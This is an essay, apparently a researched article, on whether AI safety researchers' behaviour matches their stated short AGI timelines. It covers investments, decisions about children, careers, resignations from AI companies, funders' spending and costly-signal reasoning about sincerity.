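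If investors are wrong, a researcher with a short timeline can do better by betting against long-term bonds than by shorting shares. Bond prices will fall as soon as other investors come to share her view, whichever kind of AGI they expect. A rise in the real yield from 2% to 3% takes about a quarter off the price of an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in thirty years. For a household, the nearest equivalent is a long fixed-rate mortgage, because the borrower keeps the old rate when new borrowers have to pay more. The researcher still needs other investors to change their minds early enough for her to use the profit.

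Low interest rates are evidence about investors as a whole, not about safety researchers' sincerity. If a thousand researchers each moved $1 million out of US government bonds, the total would be $1 billion in a market of roughly $30 trillion, too little to have a visible effect on the yield. Small risks are also hard to detect in rates. If every investor adopted Hubinger's minimum, ten-year real yields would rise by only about one percentage point, which government borrowing or a boom in data-centre construction could also cause. If they all adopted Soares's, yields would rise by at least seven points. No such rise has happened, so investors as a whole don't agree with Soares, though he has never claimed that they do.

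In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for smaller changes in US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had convinced investors that doom or abundance was nearer, yields should have risen. In their model, the fall means investors came to expect slower consumption growth or thought such extreme outcomes less likely. Investors may have started to fear for their incomes, as in the last row of the table. They may also have expected better models than they got, so yields could fall even after a release that impressed outsiders. With so few major releases, other economic news could also explain part of the fall.

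## Decisions about having children

Raising a child to adulthood takes about eighteen years, which is longer than some safety researchers expect humanity to last. But people with similar timelines have made opposite choices about having children, and some on each side have publicly explained why. This limits how much can be inferred about a researcher's beliefs from her family. Her family still looks like better evidence than her investments, because hardly anyone would have a baby to win an argument or forgo one they wanted for the sake of appearances.

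### Deciding against a child

The forum member who had opted out of workplace pensions also wrote that plans for a second child were "put on hold indefinitely" because his timelines shortened sharply in 2020. He and his wife both badly wanted another child and could have had one by the time he wrote. This is unusually good evidence because the change went against his own wishes, but it isn't conclusive. The pandemic began the same year and led many couples to put off having a baby, and he was living apart from his family for much of the time, though he attributed that to his timelines too.

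A contributor to the forum discussion *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* gave a very similar account, and may be the same person. They did not have a second child because their timeline had gone from a 30% chance by 2040 to more than 70%, and it had shortened again since. They thought the decision depended largely on whether a person was working to reduce the risk from AI and whether a child would seriously interfere with that work. They believed it would in their case, but might have had the child if they had been working in accountancy with the same timeline.

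The safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic wrote in *Mourning a life without AI* that he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's but probably won't get to. He co-wrote METR's 2025 paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within twenty years, but he also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years. He considered raising a simulated family there, in a copy of the old world, but rejected the idea because he thought that if the children could feel, it would be wrong to make them live in a worse world than the one outside.

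Nina, a commenter who works in AI, replied that AGI made Jurkovic unwilling, rather than unable, to raise a family. She thought he had a better than 90% chance of raising one in a fairly normal way if he tried. They disagreed partly about the forecast, since she put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about 1%, and partly about what "having a family" means. Jurkovic meant raising a child from birth to eighteen. He put the chance of doom within two years below 20%, so he agreed that he could probably have a baby and see it reach its first birthday.

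His essay is weaker evidence than the postponed second child. It describes what he expected to do, which he can still change, and it doesn't mention a plan he had already made with a partner to have children.

### Having children anyway

Another contributor to *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares now heads. This person was having a child that year and offered the decision as an example of acting on their stated views, despite belonging to roughly "the doomiest of doom-forecasters". They also wrote that putting a lot of weight on disaster arriving in two years is a solid argument for not spending those two years pregnant or with an infant. This weakens the objection that having a child proves they didn't believe the forecasts.

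Daniel Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that his forecasts still gave him nightmares, but that he had his wife, children and friends and kept "plugging along". He had begun to expect AGI in his lifetime, perhaps within a decade or so, when the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Any child born before then was born when he held an earlier forecast, and so is no evidence of whether he acts on his present one.

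The same is true of many parents who have only recently begun to worry. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs. In September 2026 she was walking home from her children's school when she read posts by AI insiders warning of human extinction, and she stopped in the street. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hubinger's warning was one of three that Anthropic researchers made public that month. Kinder's fear may be as strong as Jurkovic's, but her children were already at school when she read the posts.

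According to the reporter Yoonseo Lee, filmmakers working on the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* asked several heads of AI companies whether it was still safe to have children, and most said yes. Their answers are weak evidence about their timelines, since a chief executive who advised against having children because of AI would have to explain why he was still building it.

### The value of a short life

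The table shows what three researchers' stated risks would mean for a child born today. It assumes a constant yearly risk and ignores all other causes of death. Since all three gave minimum risks, the results are upper limits.

| Speaker | Stated risk that humanity dies out | Chance of reaching eighteen | Average years lived before eighteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no fear of AI | none | 100% | 18 |
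| Hubinger | over 10% in ten years | 83% | 16.4 |
| Jurkovic | over 50% in twenty years | 54% | 13.4 |
| Soares | over 50% in ten years | 29% | 10.3 |

Parents who see childhood mainly as preparation for adult life will care most about the third column, where Jurkovic's forecast is close to 50%. Those who think each year of childhood is good in itself will care more about the last column, and may feel that thirteen good years are well worth having.

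One respondent to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* took the second view. He is a young doctor in India, not an AI researcher, and thinks he is more likely than not to be dead by his forties. He intends to have children even though he thinks they probably won't survive childhood. He wrote that he would rather have lived even if he had died at five. In another discussion, *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a parent asked two of their children, aged nine and seven, and both said they were very glad to exist even if everyone died in the next few years. This is weak evidence, because happy children will seldom tell a parent that they regret being born.

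The other side thinks it is wrong to have a child you expect to die young. One of Jurkovic's readers, who objects to having children in general, said that no one sets out to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. Such a child would learn that their parents had never expected them to drive a car or have a first kiss. Another reader replied that a child with cancer dies before her friends do, whereas in an extinction all children born on the same day would lose the same years.

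Several people pointed out that parents used to have children even though about half died before growing up. One contributor saw a flaw in the comparison. If each of three children has an independent 50% chance of surviving, the parents have a 12.5% chance of losing all three. If there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone and it otherwise kills no one, the chance of losing all three is 50%. The average number of survivors is 1.5 in both cases, but a parent who mainly wants to avoid losing every child would find the second case much worse.

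Many people who would have children assume that death from AI would be quick. People who fear that an AI might keep humans alive in misery give this as a separate reason not to have children, and one forum member said it was their main reason. A parent's p(doom) alone doesn't show which of these outcomes she expects.

AGI could also disrupt a child's prospects without killing anyone. The person who started *Would you have a baby in 2024* had just read a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether the last human who would ever be employable at intellectual work had been born in 2016 or 2020. A reader replied that parents already run a similar risk, since any child may have an intellectual disability, and that people who would love that child anyway have no new reason to hesitate. Another parent didn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, but thought that in more than half of the likely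 futures she would have a very satisfying life, partly because she wouldn't have a job.

### The parents' own lives

A contributor to *Would you have a baby in 2024* thought people who want children risk almost nothing by having them. The contributor argued that the family will have a wonderful future if AI goes well, and that it won't matter who had children if AI kills everyone soon. Others replied that having a child would matter a great deal until AI killed everyone, because a parent who expects her child to die has more to be anxious about than someone who fears only for herself. One of Jurkovic's readers didn't want to feel helpless to protect a newborn.

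The work of parenthood also comes early, while many of its rewards come later. Suppose that each of the first three years reduces a parent's happiness by twice as much as each later year adds. With no risk from AI, she has a net gain once the child is past nine. With a constant yearly risk of extinction below about 11%, she should still expect a net gain by the child's eighteenth birthday. Soares's minimum of 6.7% is below that threshold. But if she were sure that the world would last exactly five years, she would be happier without the child, because the two later years would make up for only a third of the happiness lost in the first three.

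People may not know whether having a child is worth it to them until they have one. One woman had assumed that a baby wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years of the birth. A month after her first was born, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was expecting her second when she described this in *Would you have a baby in 2024*. Her timeline had shortened since her first pregnancy, but she had become more willing to have children.

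Would-be parents also have to consider that their AGI timelines may be wrong. Julia Wise, who works on community support in the effective altruism movement and is married to Jeff Kaufman, makes this point about bringing up children in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She writes that in 1750 it would have been premature to stop teaching a child blacksmithing because factories were coming. She doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who leaves her children unprepared for a fairly normal future.

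The harm from a mistaken forecast depends heavily on age. A man of 25 who waits five years to see how AI develops will probably still be able to have children, but a woman of 39 who does the same may well have lost her chance. Even if their timelines are identical, he has a good reason to wait and she has a good reason to start now. One contributor to *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* advised everyone who wants children to have them early, because rapid change may take up much of a parent's attention and older children need less of it.

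The argument about urgent work applies mainly to people who think they can reduce the danger. Someone who expects humanity's fate to be decided in the next five years, and expects to contribute to the outcome, may see a year of broken sleep as a serious loss. Others thought it wrong to treat such a personal decision as a question of productivity. Concern for their children can also lead people into safety work. One newcomer said their only motive for joining the field was that every timeline seemed to end with AGI killing their children or grandchildren. So if safety researchers had more children than other people, part of the reason might be that some of them joined the field because they were parents.

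### What the birth rate could show

A critic can infer almost nothing from a 30-year-old researcher having no children, because graduates tend to have their first child later than other people. American mothers were 27.5 years old on average at their first birth in 2023, according to the US National Center for Health Statistics. An analysis of 2016 birth certificates for The New York Times put the average at about 30 for mothers with a college degree and about 32 for all first-time mothers in San Francisco, where many AI companies have offices. Few people there could have been delaying children because of AI in 2016.

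Many highly educated people never have children. The Pew Research Center used Census Bureau surveys from 2012 and 2014 to estimate that 22% of American women aged 40 to 44 with at least a master's degree had no children. Men, who make up most of the AI field, are more likely than women to be childless at that age, partly because they tend to become parents later.

Suppose, for illustration, that fear of AI raised the childless share in this age group from 22% to 32%, which would be a large effect. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a woman expected an early catastrophe should raise it only to 59% on learning that she had no children, or lower it to 47% on learning that she had a child. The difference would be smaller still at 28, when most graduates have no children whatever they think of AI.

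People's own explanations can mix these causes. One 34-year-old forum member said AGI had made having biological children less likely. But the member and an older partner didn't expect to be ready for another three years, so their chances were already low. If researchers had asked only whether AI had affected the couple's plans, they would have recorded a yes and missed the other reasons.

A study would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 22% to 32% at the usual 5% significance level. Jurkovic estimates that there are a few hundred AI safety researchers in the world, and only a fraction of them are in their early forties. A study could instead compare researchers with machine-learning engineers of the same age, sex, income and city who have long timelines, but the matching could hide part of the effect. If someone moves to San Francisco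 or avoids a serious relationship because of her timeline, comparing her with other single people in San Francisco would miss the effect of those choices on whether she has children.

A better study would start before people's views changed and record each person's timeline, p(doom) and wish for children every year. It would also record their partner's views, since couples make the decision together. It could then compare births among people whose timelines had shortened with births among similar people whose timelines had not. It would also have to ask people why they did or did not have children, because opposite effects could cancel out. If short timelines persuaded thirty researchers to give up on having children and persuaded thirty others, who would otherwise never have had children, to have one before it was too late, the share of parents would stay the same.

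## Careers, education and the plans of organisations

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left before finishing her degree. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She thought AGI would lead to human extinction in a large majority of scenarios, given how people are working towards it. She was not an established safety researcher when she left.

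Decisions about finishing a degree are a better test of whether researchers act on short timelines than decisions about pensions or children, because AGI of any kind would make a degree less valuable. How short a timeline must be to justify leaving depends on how much of the degree is left. Suppose each year of study costs a student a year's wages, and the finished degree raises her wages by 30% for the next forty years. The table shows how likely ordinary wages must be to end in any given year before she gains by leaving.

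| Years of study left | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|
| One | 23% |
| Two | 12% |
| Four | 6% |

Fees and impatience would lower these thresholds, and other benefits of university would raise them. A student who enrolled in 2023 had about two years left when Forbes published Blair's story in August 2025. She should finish if the risk is Soares's minimum of 6.7% a year and leave if it is Shlegeris's 20%. But Blair didn't give a probability, and she needn't have had a very high one in mind. Even at Soares's minimum, she would have had a 13% chance of dying before she graduated, which is enough to worry about.

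Her leaving is weak evidence on its own, because many students are dropping out to join AI start-ups, according to Futurism, and they presumably expect to benefit from AI.

### Changing research plans

Academic careers take even longer to yield rewards. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist known for early work on diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators), spoke to young researchers at Stanford in June 2026. He argued that if AGI arrives within three years, a doctorate followed by temporary posts and then tenure is no longer a safe plan. According to a Chinese account of the talk, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), his reasons were that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown about ten-million-fold in a decade, and that a single prompt might soon produce a better result than one that took someone two years. He recommended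 working on problems that become easier to solve as AI improves, and listed AI safety among the fields worth entering.

This is advice to other people, so he gave up nothing by offering it. A student could also follow it without believing in extinction. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), the writer Alberto Romero discusses a survey that asked mathematicians about their chances of staying in academic mathematics after a doctorate or temporary post. He treats the result as a sign of a dying field. A mathematician may leave because AI proves theorems faster than she can, even if she expects to live a long life.

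In the forum thread from before GPT-4, one member had given up work on group rationality and on how to choose research priorities because, given their timeline, both seemed too slow and only indirectly relevant to AI. Another was moving into AI work after their timeline shortened by about twenty years in a few months. A third had become more interested in AI governance but kept the same career because they saw nothing very useful they could do in the field, so their unchanged career is poor evidence that they doubted their timeline.

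*The Game Board has been Flipped* urged safety researchers to reconsider their plans because recent developments had made many governance strategies, and probably some technical ones, obsolete. It listed shorter timelines alongside Donald Trump's presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek, spending on data centres and several other changes. Someone who switched projects after reading it might therefore have been responding to Trump's presidency rather than to shorter timelines.

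A researcher can also abandon slow work without thinking AGI will probably come soon. Suppose she gives a short timeline only a 20% chance but thinks her work would matter ten times as much if it proved right. She should plan mainly for that case, because 20% × 10 is more than 80% × 1. Outsiders may see her hurrying and conclude that she is confident AGI will come early. Forethought, a research group, questions whether work aimed at early AGI matters more. It argues that such work can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more, but that the future is worth more by default if AGI arrives on a medium timeline.

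The same reasoning can justify a long period of training. A writer of careers advice estimated that people could have about ten times as much influence later if they first built up skills, organisations or a movement. If that is right, training is worthwhile unless the chance that it finishes too late is above 90%. If training only doubles a person's influence, the threshold is 50%. So a researcher whose median for AGI is 2029 might reasonably start a five-year doctorate, depending on how much she thinks it would help and how likely she thinks later dates are. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that considering other people's views made his own range of dates a bit wider, moving his median later but also raising his probability of AGI arriving very soon.

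Not everyone who keeps a slow plan has done such a calculation. One forum user plans to earn money, retire early and then do something useful for AI safety. He had considered skipping the first two steps because timelines had shortened, but he felt less anxious with savings.

The biggest sacrifice anyone described in the earlier thread concerned where to live. The man who put off a second child spent two-thirds of his time in San Francisco while his wife and child were in Boston. He wrote that if he still had the thirty-year timeline he held in 2019, he would probably have settled in Boston even if he got less done. His explanation is stronger evidence than the living arrangement alone, because ambitious people also live apart from their families for ordinary careers. He identified the forecast that had changed and said what he would have done otherwise, though both claims are self-reported.

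### Resignations

The decision to leave an AI company doesn't have to depend on when someone expects AGI. Someone who thinks her employer may be building something that will kill everyone has reason to quit whether she expects it to arrive in 2028 or 2045.

Jacob Coxon, who trained models and was not a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Employees who leave within six months keep none of their shares. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He didn't say publicly how much the shares he gave up were worth, and he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

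The lost shares are evidence against the theory that his warning was a sales pitch, but they are little evidence of when he expected disaster. Even if he put the risk at 20% a year, he would have given himself less than a 4% chance of dying in the two months before his shares vested. He more likely left early because he no longer wanted to contribute to the work, or because people would trust his warning more if he owned no Anthropic stock.

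Coxon's resignation thread is also vague about dates. He wrote that "the people building AI" believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", so he attributes the date to colleagues. He also thought that American companies might agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. If such measures worked, they would push back any predicted date.

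Some people who share Coxon's fears have stayed at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger kept his job, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying the company is "trying its best". Coxon's explanation was that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must build AI themselves because nobody else will act responsibly.

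Nate Soares had also thought staying might do more good. When Coxon contacted him a day or two before resigning, Soares suggested he consider organising his coworkers instead. According to Gioino, Soares told a podcast that he was "super glad" Coxon had ignored him. If even Soares could suggest staying at an AI company, critics can't treat staying as a sign of disbelief.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger documented financial risk. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that he wrote that he had lost confidence the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and told them they would lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million,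 and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

He seems to have kept his vested equity. After journalists published the documents, OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity and never would, and it released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it (Quartz quotes the statement). But he couldn't have counted on this when he refused to sign, so the risk he took is still evidence of what he believed in April 2024.

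By taking that risk, Kokotajlo kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI. He said at the time that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say and was a bit scared of media attention, which suggests he wasn't planning a publicity campaign. But refusing to sign also protected his future in the field. One forum user argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement should probably not lead a safety organisation. Another asked whether he would have done more good by signing and giving the money away, and someone convinced of the danger might have made either choice.

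A short timeline would have made the shares somewhat easier to give up. If he couldn't have sold them for four years, and thought there was a 50% chance that money would be useless by then, they would have been worth about $1 million to him instead of $2 million, ignoring interest. Refusing would imply that he valued his freedom to speak at $1 million or more, and someone with no fear of AI who valued it at $2 million would have made the same choice. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he cared about how OpenAI behaved, but weak evidence about his timeline.

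Those dates have moved several times since. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland made their timelines later in 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that, over three months, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November he gave a better than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). His resignation is equally consistent with all of these forecasts.

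### How fast a funder should spend

Charitable funders have to decide how much to spend on safety research now and how much to invest for later. A forum post on timelines and giving presented a simple model of this decision.

In one model, a group of donors starts with a fixed amount of money and decides once a decade how much of it to spend on research, while the rest earns a return. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and avoiding extinction takes an unknown amount of research. If the donors have funded enough by then, humanity survives and they get satisfaction equal to the logarithm of the money they have left. Otherwise everyone dies. Spending early makes it more likely that enough research exists if AGI comes soon, but waiting lets the money grow.

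| Median for AGI | Best spending rate in the model |
|---|---|
| In a century | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |
| Around 2050 | Up to 3% a year, starting within a few decades of the median |
| In a decade | 5% a year for ten years, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |

Shorter timelines therefore call for faster spending, but the highest rate in these examples is surprisingly low because they assume that money stays useful after AGI. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. A funder who expects AGI in ten years might therefore spend 5% a year or everything immediately, depending on how useful she expects money to be afterwards.

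Even spending 5% a year would not stand out, because American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly that share of their investment assets each year. If the investments earn 5% after inflation, the fund does not shrink. A foundation spending at the model's rate for a ten-year timeline would therefore look from outside as though it planned to operate forever.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, shows how hard it is to compare a real funder with the model. It gave roughly $50 million to AI safety in 2023. Its main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had a fortune of more than $10 billion, so the grants came to less than 0.5% of it, well below the model's peak rate for AGI in 2050. But the couple also fund global health, farm animal welfare and many other causes. If they had set aside $1 billion for AI safety, the same grants would have been 5% of that sum,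 which is the model's rate for AGI in a decade. The funder later said that it had expanded its grants for technical safety research too slowly, partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff. The model can't represent such delays because it assumes that money turns into research instantly.

The Kaufmans' published accounts are easier to compare with the model. The $72,000 they took out of ordinary savings in 2025 was about 7% of the roughly $1 million they would have after paying off their house, which is above the model's highest rate. Counting their retirement contributions, though, their savings fell by only about 2%.

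The model's creator also tried applying it to labour. With a median AGI date of 2050 and a 20% yearly return on recruiting and training researchers, the best plan was to only recruit and train until 2050, and then start research. The creator wasn't sure this version was right, but it suggests that a safety group that spends its time teaching students may expect a high return on teaching, whatever its timeline.

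### Leases, reserves and the people who sign them

Taking a long lease or buying property may not mean that an organisation expects an ordinary future, because a building can be useful straight away and an owner can sell it later. In 2022 Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, bought a former hotel in Berkeley for about $16.5 million and turned it into a conference centre. It borrowed the money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work.

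A tenant who expects extinction has even less reason to avoid a long lease, because they would owe no rent afterwards. Suppose a safety group can rent an office for $1 million a year on a ten-year lease or $1.2 million a year on a lease renewed annually. If it takes the ten-year lease and closes early, it can sublet the office for 70% of the rent.

| What happens | Total rent, ten-year lease | Total rent, yearly lease |
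|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone after four years | $4.0 million | $4.8 million |
| AI makes the group unnecessary after four years | $5.8 million | $4.8 million |
| The group works on for ten years | $10.0 million | $12.0 million |

The ten-year lease costs more than the yearly one only if people survive AGI and the group no longer needs an office. If the group's director assigns the three outcomes probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, the expected cost is about $6.2 million for the ten-year lease and $7.0 million for the yearly one. She should therefore sign the ten-year lease, even though she thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will end the group's work after four years.

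A group's financial reserves mostly reflect how far it trusts its donors. After the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had promised large sums to AI safety and related causes, charities discussed how much money to keep in reserve and how much power short grants give to funders. A group that depends on a yearly grant with an 80% chance of renewal has only about a 51% chance of getting three renewals in a row. Such a group would be sensible to keep a year or two of expenses in the bank even if all its staff expected AGI by 2029. One participant in a later discussion doubted that such long financial security suited AI work, which changes faster than the fight against malaria, for example.

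An organisation's contracts are also weak evidence of what its staff believe. Ten researchers whose median AGI forecasts range from 2028 to 2045 may share one office lease, which the director signs after talking to a board, a lawyer and a landlord. A researcher who thinks the lease is too long can hardly act on that view alone.

The AI Futures Project is a more informative case because its forecasters run it and publish their dates. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced in *AI 2040* a scenario that had taken up most of their time for a year. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group hadn't decided whether to start another large scenario, and noted that "these megaprojects take so much time". On Kokotajlo's April forecast, another year-long project would have taken about half the time left before AI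 could replace software engineers. This may explain their hesitation, though people often hesitate to start another long document after spending a year on one.

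## Telling sincere claims from incentive-driven ones

A researcher who signs a ten-year lease, keeps paying into a pension or has a baby may still believe that AGI is close. To test whether she does, an observer has to look for something she would do if she believed it and wouldn't do otherwise. The table compares four explanations for a stated short timeline, assuming that she also states a risk of extinction high enough to make saving less worthwhile.

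| Observation | Honest, and acts on it | Honest, but lives as usual | Believes it because it pays, and acts on it | Doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops saving and tells nobody | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Stops saving and says so publicly | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely if it impresses people |
| Gives a later date in private than in public | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
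| Starts saving again when her forecast moves later | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Changes her public forecast when her funding changes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Unpublicised changes in saving are good evidence that researchers believe their timelines, and a gap between their private and public forecasts is good evidence that they are pretending. But financial behaviour can't distinguish someone who believes a timeline because of incentives from someone who would believe it anyway, since both may make the same choices. They differ only in how their forecasts respond when the incentives change.

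### Costly signals

Economists use the idea of a costly signal to explain why some actions are more convincing than words. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If only able people find a degree worth the effort, employers can trust it as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

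Giving up a pension could work in the same way. Suppose that stopping her contributions would leave a researcher $3,000 a year worse off if she expects an ordinary retirement, because she would lose tax relief and her employer's contributions. If she expects to die before she can collect, stopping would leave her $500 a year better off, because she would rather spend the money now. If nobody else knew about her choice, she would stop only if she expected to die that early.

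An audience changes this. If its admiration for stopping is worth $1,000 a year, a pretender still loses by copying the believer. If it is worth $10,000 a year, because it brings paid talks or helps sell a book, the pretender comes out $7,000 ahead by stopping too. The sacrifice is as large as before, but it no longer distinguishes the two. A costly signal is convincing only if it costs a pretender more than it earns, and a public sacrifice for a cause can earn a lot from its supporters.

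### The story about smoking

In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told the CBS programme *Face the Nation* that "so many AI researchers have started smoking" to show other researchers how much they believe in AI. This sounds like a costly signal. *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* (Gruber, 2026) quotes his explanation that the researchers expect AI to cure cancer and are showing that their "chips are all in".

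Sankar's claim that AI researchers are smoking is second-hand, and he named no one. *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that he cited no evidence and that it is unclear how many researchers smoke for the reason he gave. Sankar is also a critic of AI safety advocates. In the same interview he called effective altruism a "millenarian doomsday cult" and said, again without evidence, that the vast majority of American AI researchers share its worldview.

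Journalists have found start-up founders who smoke, but founders have reasons to smoke besides their AGI timelines. Maxwell (2026), in *Smoking Becomes Trendy In Silicon Valley*, reports that some took it up partly because cigarette breaks are a relaxed way to meet investors. One investor, Jake Jolis, said that founders who smoke can seem less anxious to please investors, which may make them more attractive to fund. He had backed two smokers and both had done well, though he doesn't look for them. The closest to a first-hand example of someone linking smoking to AI progress is Avi Schiffmann, whose company makes a wearable AI device. He said that AI robots were supposed to have cured lung cancer by the time a smoker got it. He isn't a safety researcher, and he may have been joking.

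Smoking for a few years is also a weaker signal than it looks, because people who quit before forty avoid about 90% of the extra risk of early death that lifelong smokers face. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that most of the alignment researchers in its sample were under thirty, so a researcher that age could smoke for a decade and still avoid most of the harm if she managed to quit. A researcher who relied on a cure for cancer to make smoking safe would be overlooking heart and lung disease, since cancer accounts for only about a third of the deaths smoking causes in the United States.

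Even if Sankar is right about the smokers, their habit could reflect either sincere belief or a wish for colleagues' approval. A researcher who is sure of a cure could smoke anywhere, while one who wants approval would smoke where her colleagues can see her. Sankar described only smoking meant for other researchers to see, which either might do. He also called it a "social delusion", and since a delusion is a belief, his complaint is that the smokers are wrong, not that they are pretending.

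A 30-year-old who expects a cure for cancer and one who expects extinction would both worry less about falling ill at sixty, although their expectations are very different. When Yanni asked forum members how short timelines had changed their lives, the suggested examples included smoking and skipping sunscreen. Nobody who answered had taken up smoking, and the respondent who had moved to join Anthropic advised readers against it.

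### A worked example

How much an observer should conclude from a sacrifice depends on how often sincere and insincere speakers make it. A sincere speaker here is anyone who believes what they say, however they came to believe it. Nobody knows the real rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of sincere speakers stop saving for retirement and 5% of insincere speakers do, perhaps because they are badly paid.

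In a hypothetical group of 100 sincere and 100 insincere speakers, 30 of the sincere and five of the insincere stop saving. Sincere speakers then make up 86% of those who stop (30 of 35) and 42% of those who continue (70 of 165). Stopping multiplies the odds of sincerity by a likelihood ratio of 6 (30/5). Continuing multiplies them by about 0.74 (70/95), which changes the odds little.

Now suppose that stopping impresses people, so 20% of insincere speakers stop too. Of the 50 speakers who have then stopped, 30 are sincere, so a speaker who has stopped has only a 60% chance of being sincere. The table shows how this chance changes for observers who start out more or less trusting.

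| Observer's initial probability that the speaker is sincere | She stops, few do it for show | She continues, few do it for show | She stops, many do it for show | She continues, many do it for show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 16% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 86% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 96% | 75% | 86% | 78% |

If many people make public sacrifices for show, a sceptic who thinks a researcher is 20% likely to be sincere and an admirer who thinks she is 80% likely to be will still disagree almost as much after learning that she has made one. This may be why such sacrifices rarely settle the argument.

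It also matters how the observer learns that a speaker has stopped saving. Suppose that only a fifth of the sincere speakers who stop mention it publicly, while everyone who stops for show does. Of the original 200 speakers, six sincere and 20 insincere ones will then announce that they have stopped. A speaker who announces this has only a 23% chance of being sincere, so hearing it should make the observer less inclined to believe her. The observer can avoid this problem by choosing whom to ask instead of relying on announcements, provided that people answer truthfully.

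Several sacrifices by the same person may be weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. Suppose that she has stopped saving, left university and moved to another city, and that each of these has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the three are independent, together they raise an even chance that she is sincere to 77%. But a pretender who wants to look convinced has the same motive for all three. If 30% of sincere speakers and 20% of insincere ones do all three, and the rest do none, the chance rises only to 60%, the same as after one sacrifice.

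### Beliefs that pay

Behaviour that requires sacrifice is even less useful for finding out why someone holds a belief. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a speaker believes her timeline because of the evidence, a 40% chance that she believes it because it benefits her, and a 20% chance that she is pretending. If 30% of each kind of believer and 5% of pretenders stop saving, then learning that she has stopped changes the probabilities to 48%, 48% and 4%. The observer can almost rule out pretence, but the two explanations for her belief are still equally likely.

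Giving something up doesn't feel like a sacrifice to a researcher who has convinced herself that AGI is near. If she expects to be dead at sixty, she won't miss a pension, whatever first made that expectation attractive. She may have convinced herself just by reading her colleagues' arguments more often than their critics', or by looking harder for mistakes in a forecast that would make her project pointless than in one that would make it urgent.

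The economists Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found such an effect at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign each team a side at random. The debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured the side they had to argue, even when the economists paid ten times as much for accurate answers. An advocate who has argued for short timelines for years, in front of friends who agree, has had more opportunity to persuade herself than these debaters, who had argued their side for only a short time.

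A large enough sacrifice can make it less plausible that someone holds a belief for its rewards. Suppose believing in a short timeline gives a researcher work she enjoys and the respect of her friends, which together are worth $20,000 a year to her. If acting on the belief costs her $5,000 a year, she still comes out ahead, but at $50,000 she would be better off without the belief. Outsiders, however, can seldom put a value on rewards like friendship. Camping's followers expected to be saved for believing, and no payment the economists could have offered them would have outweighed that.

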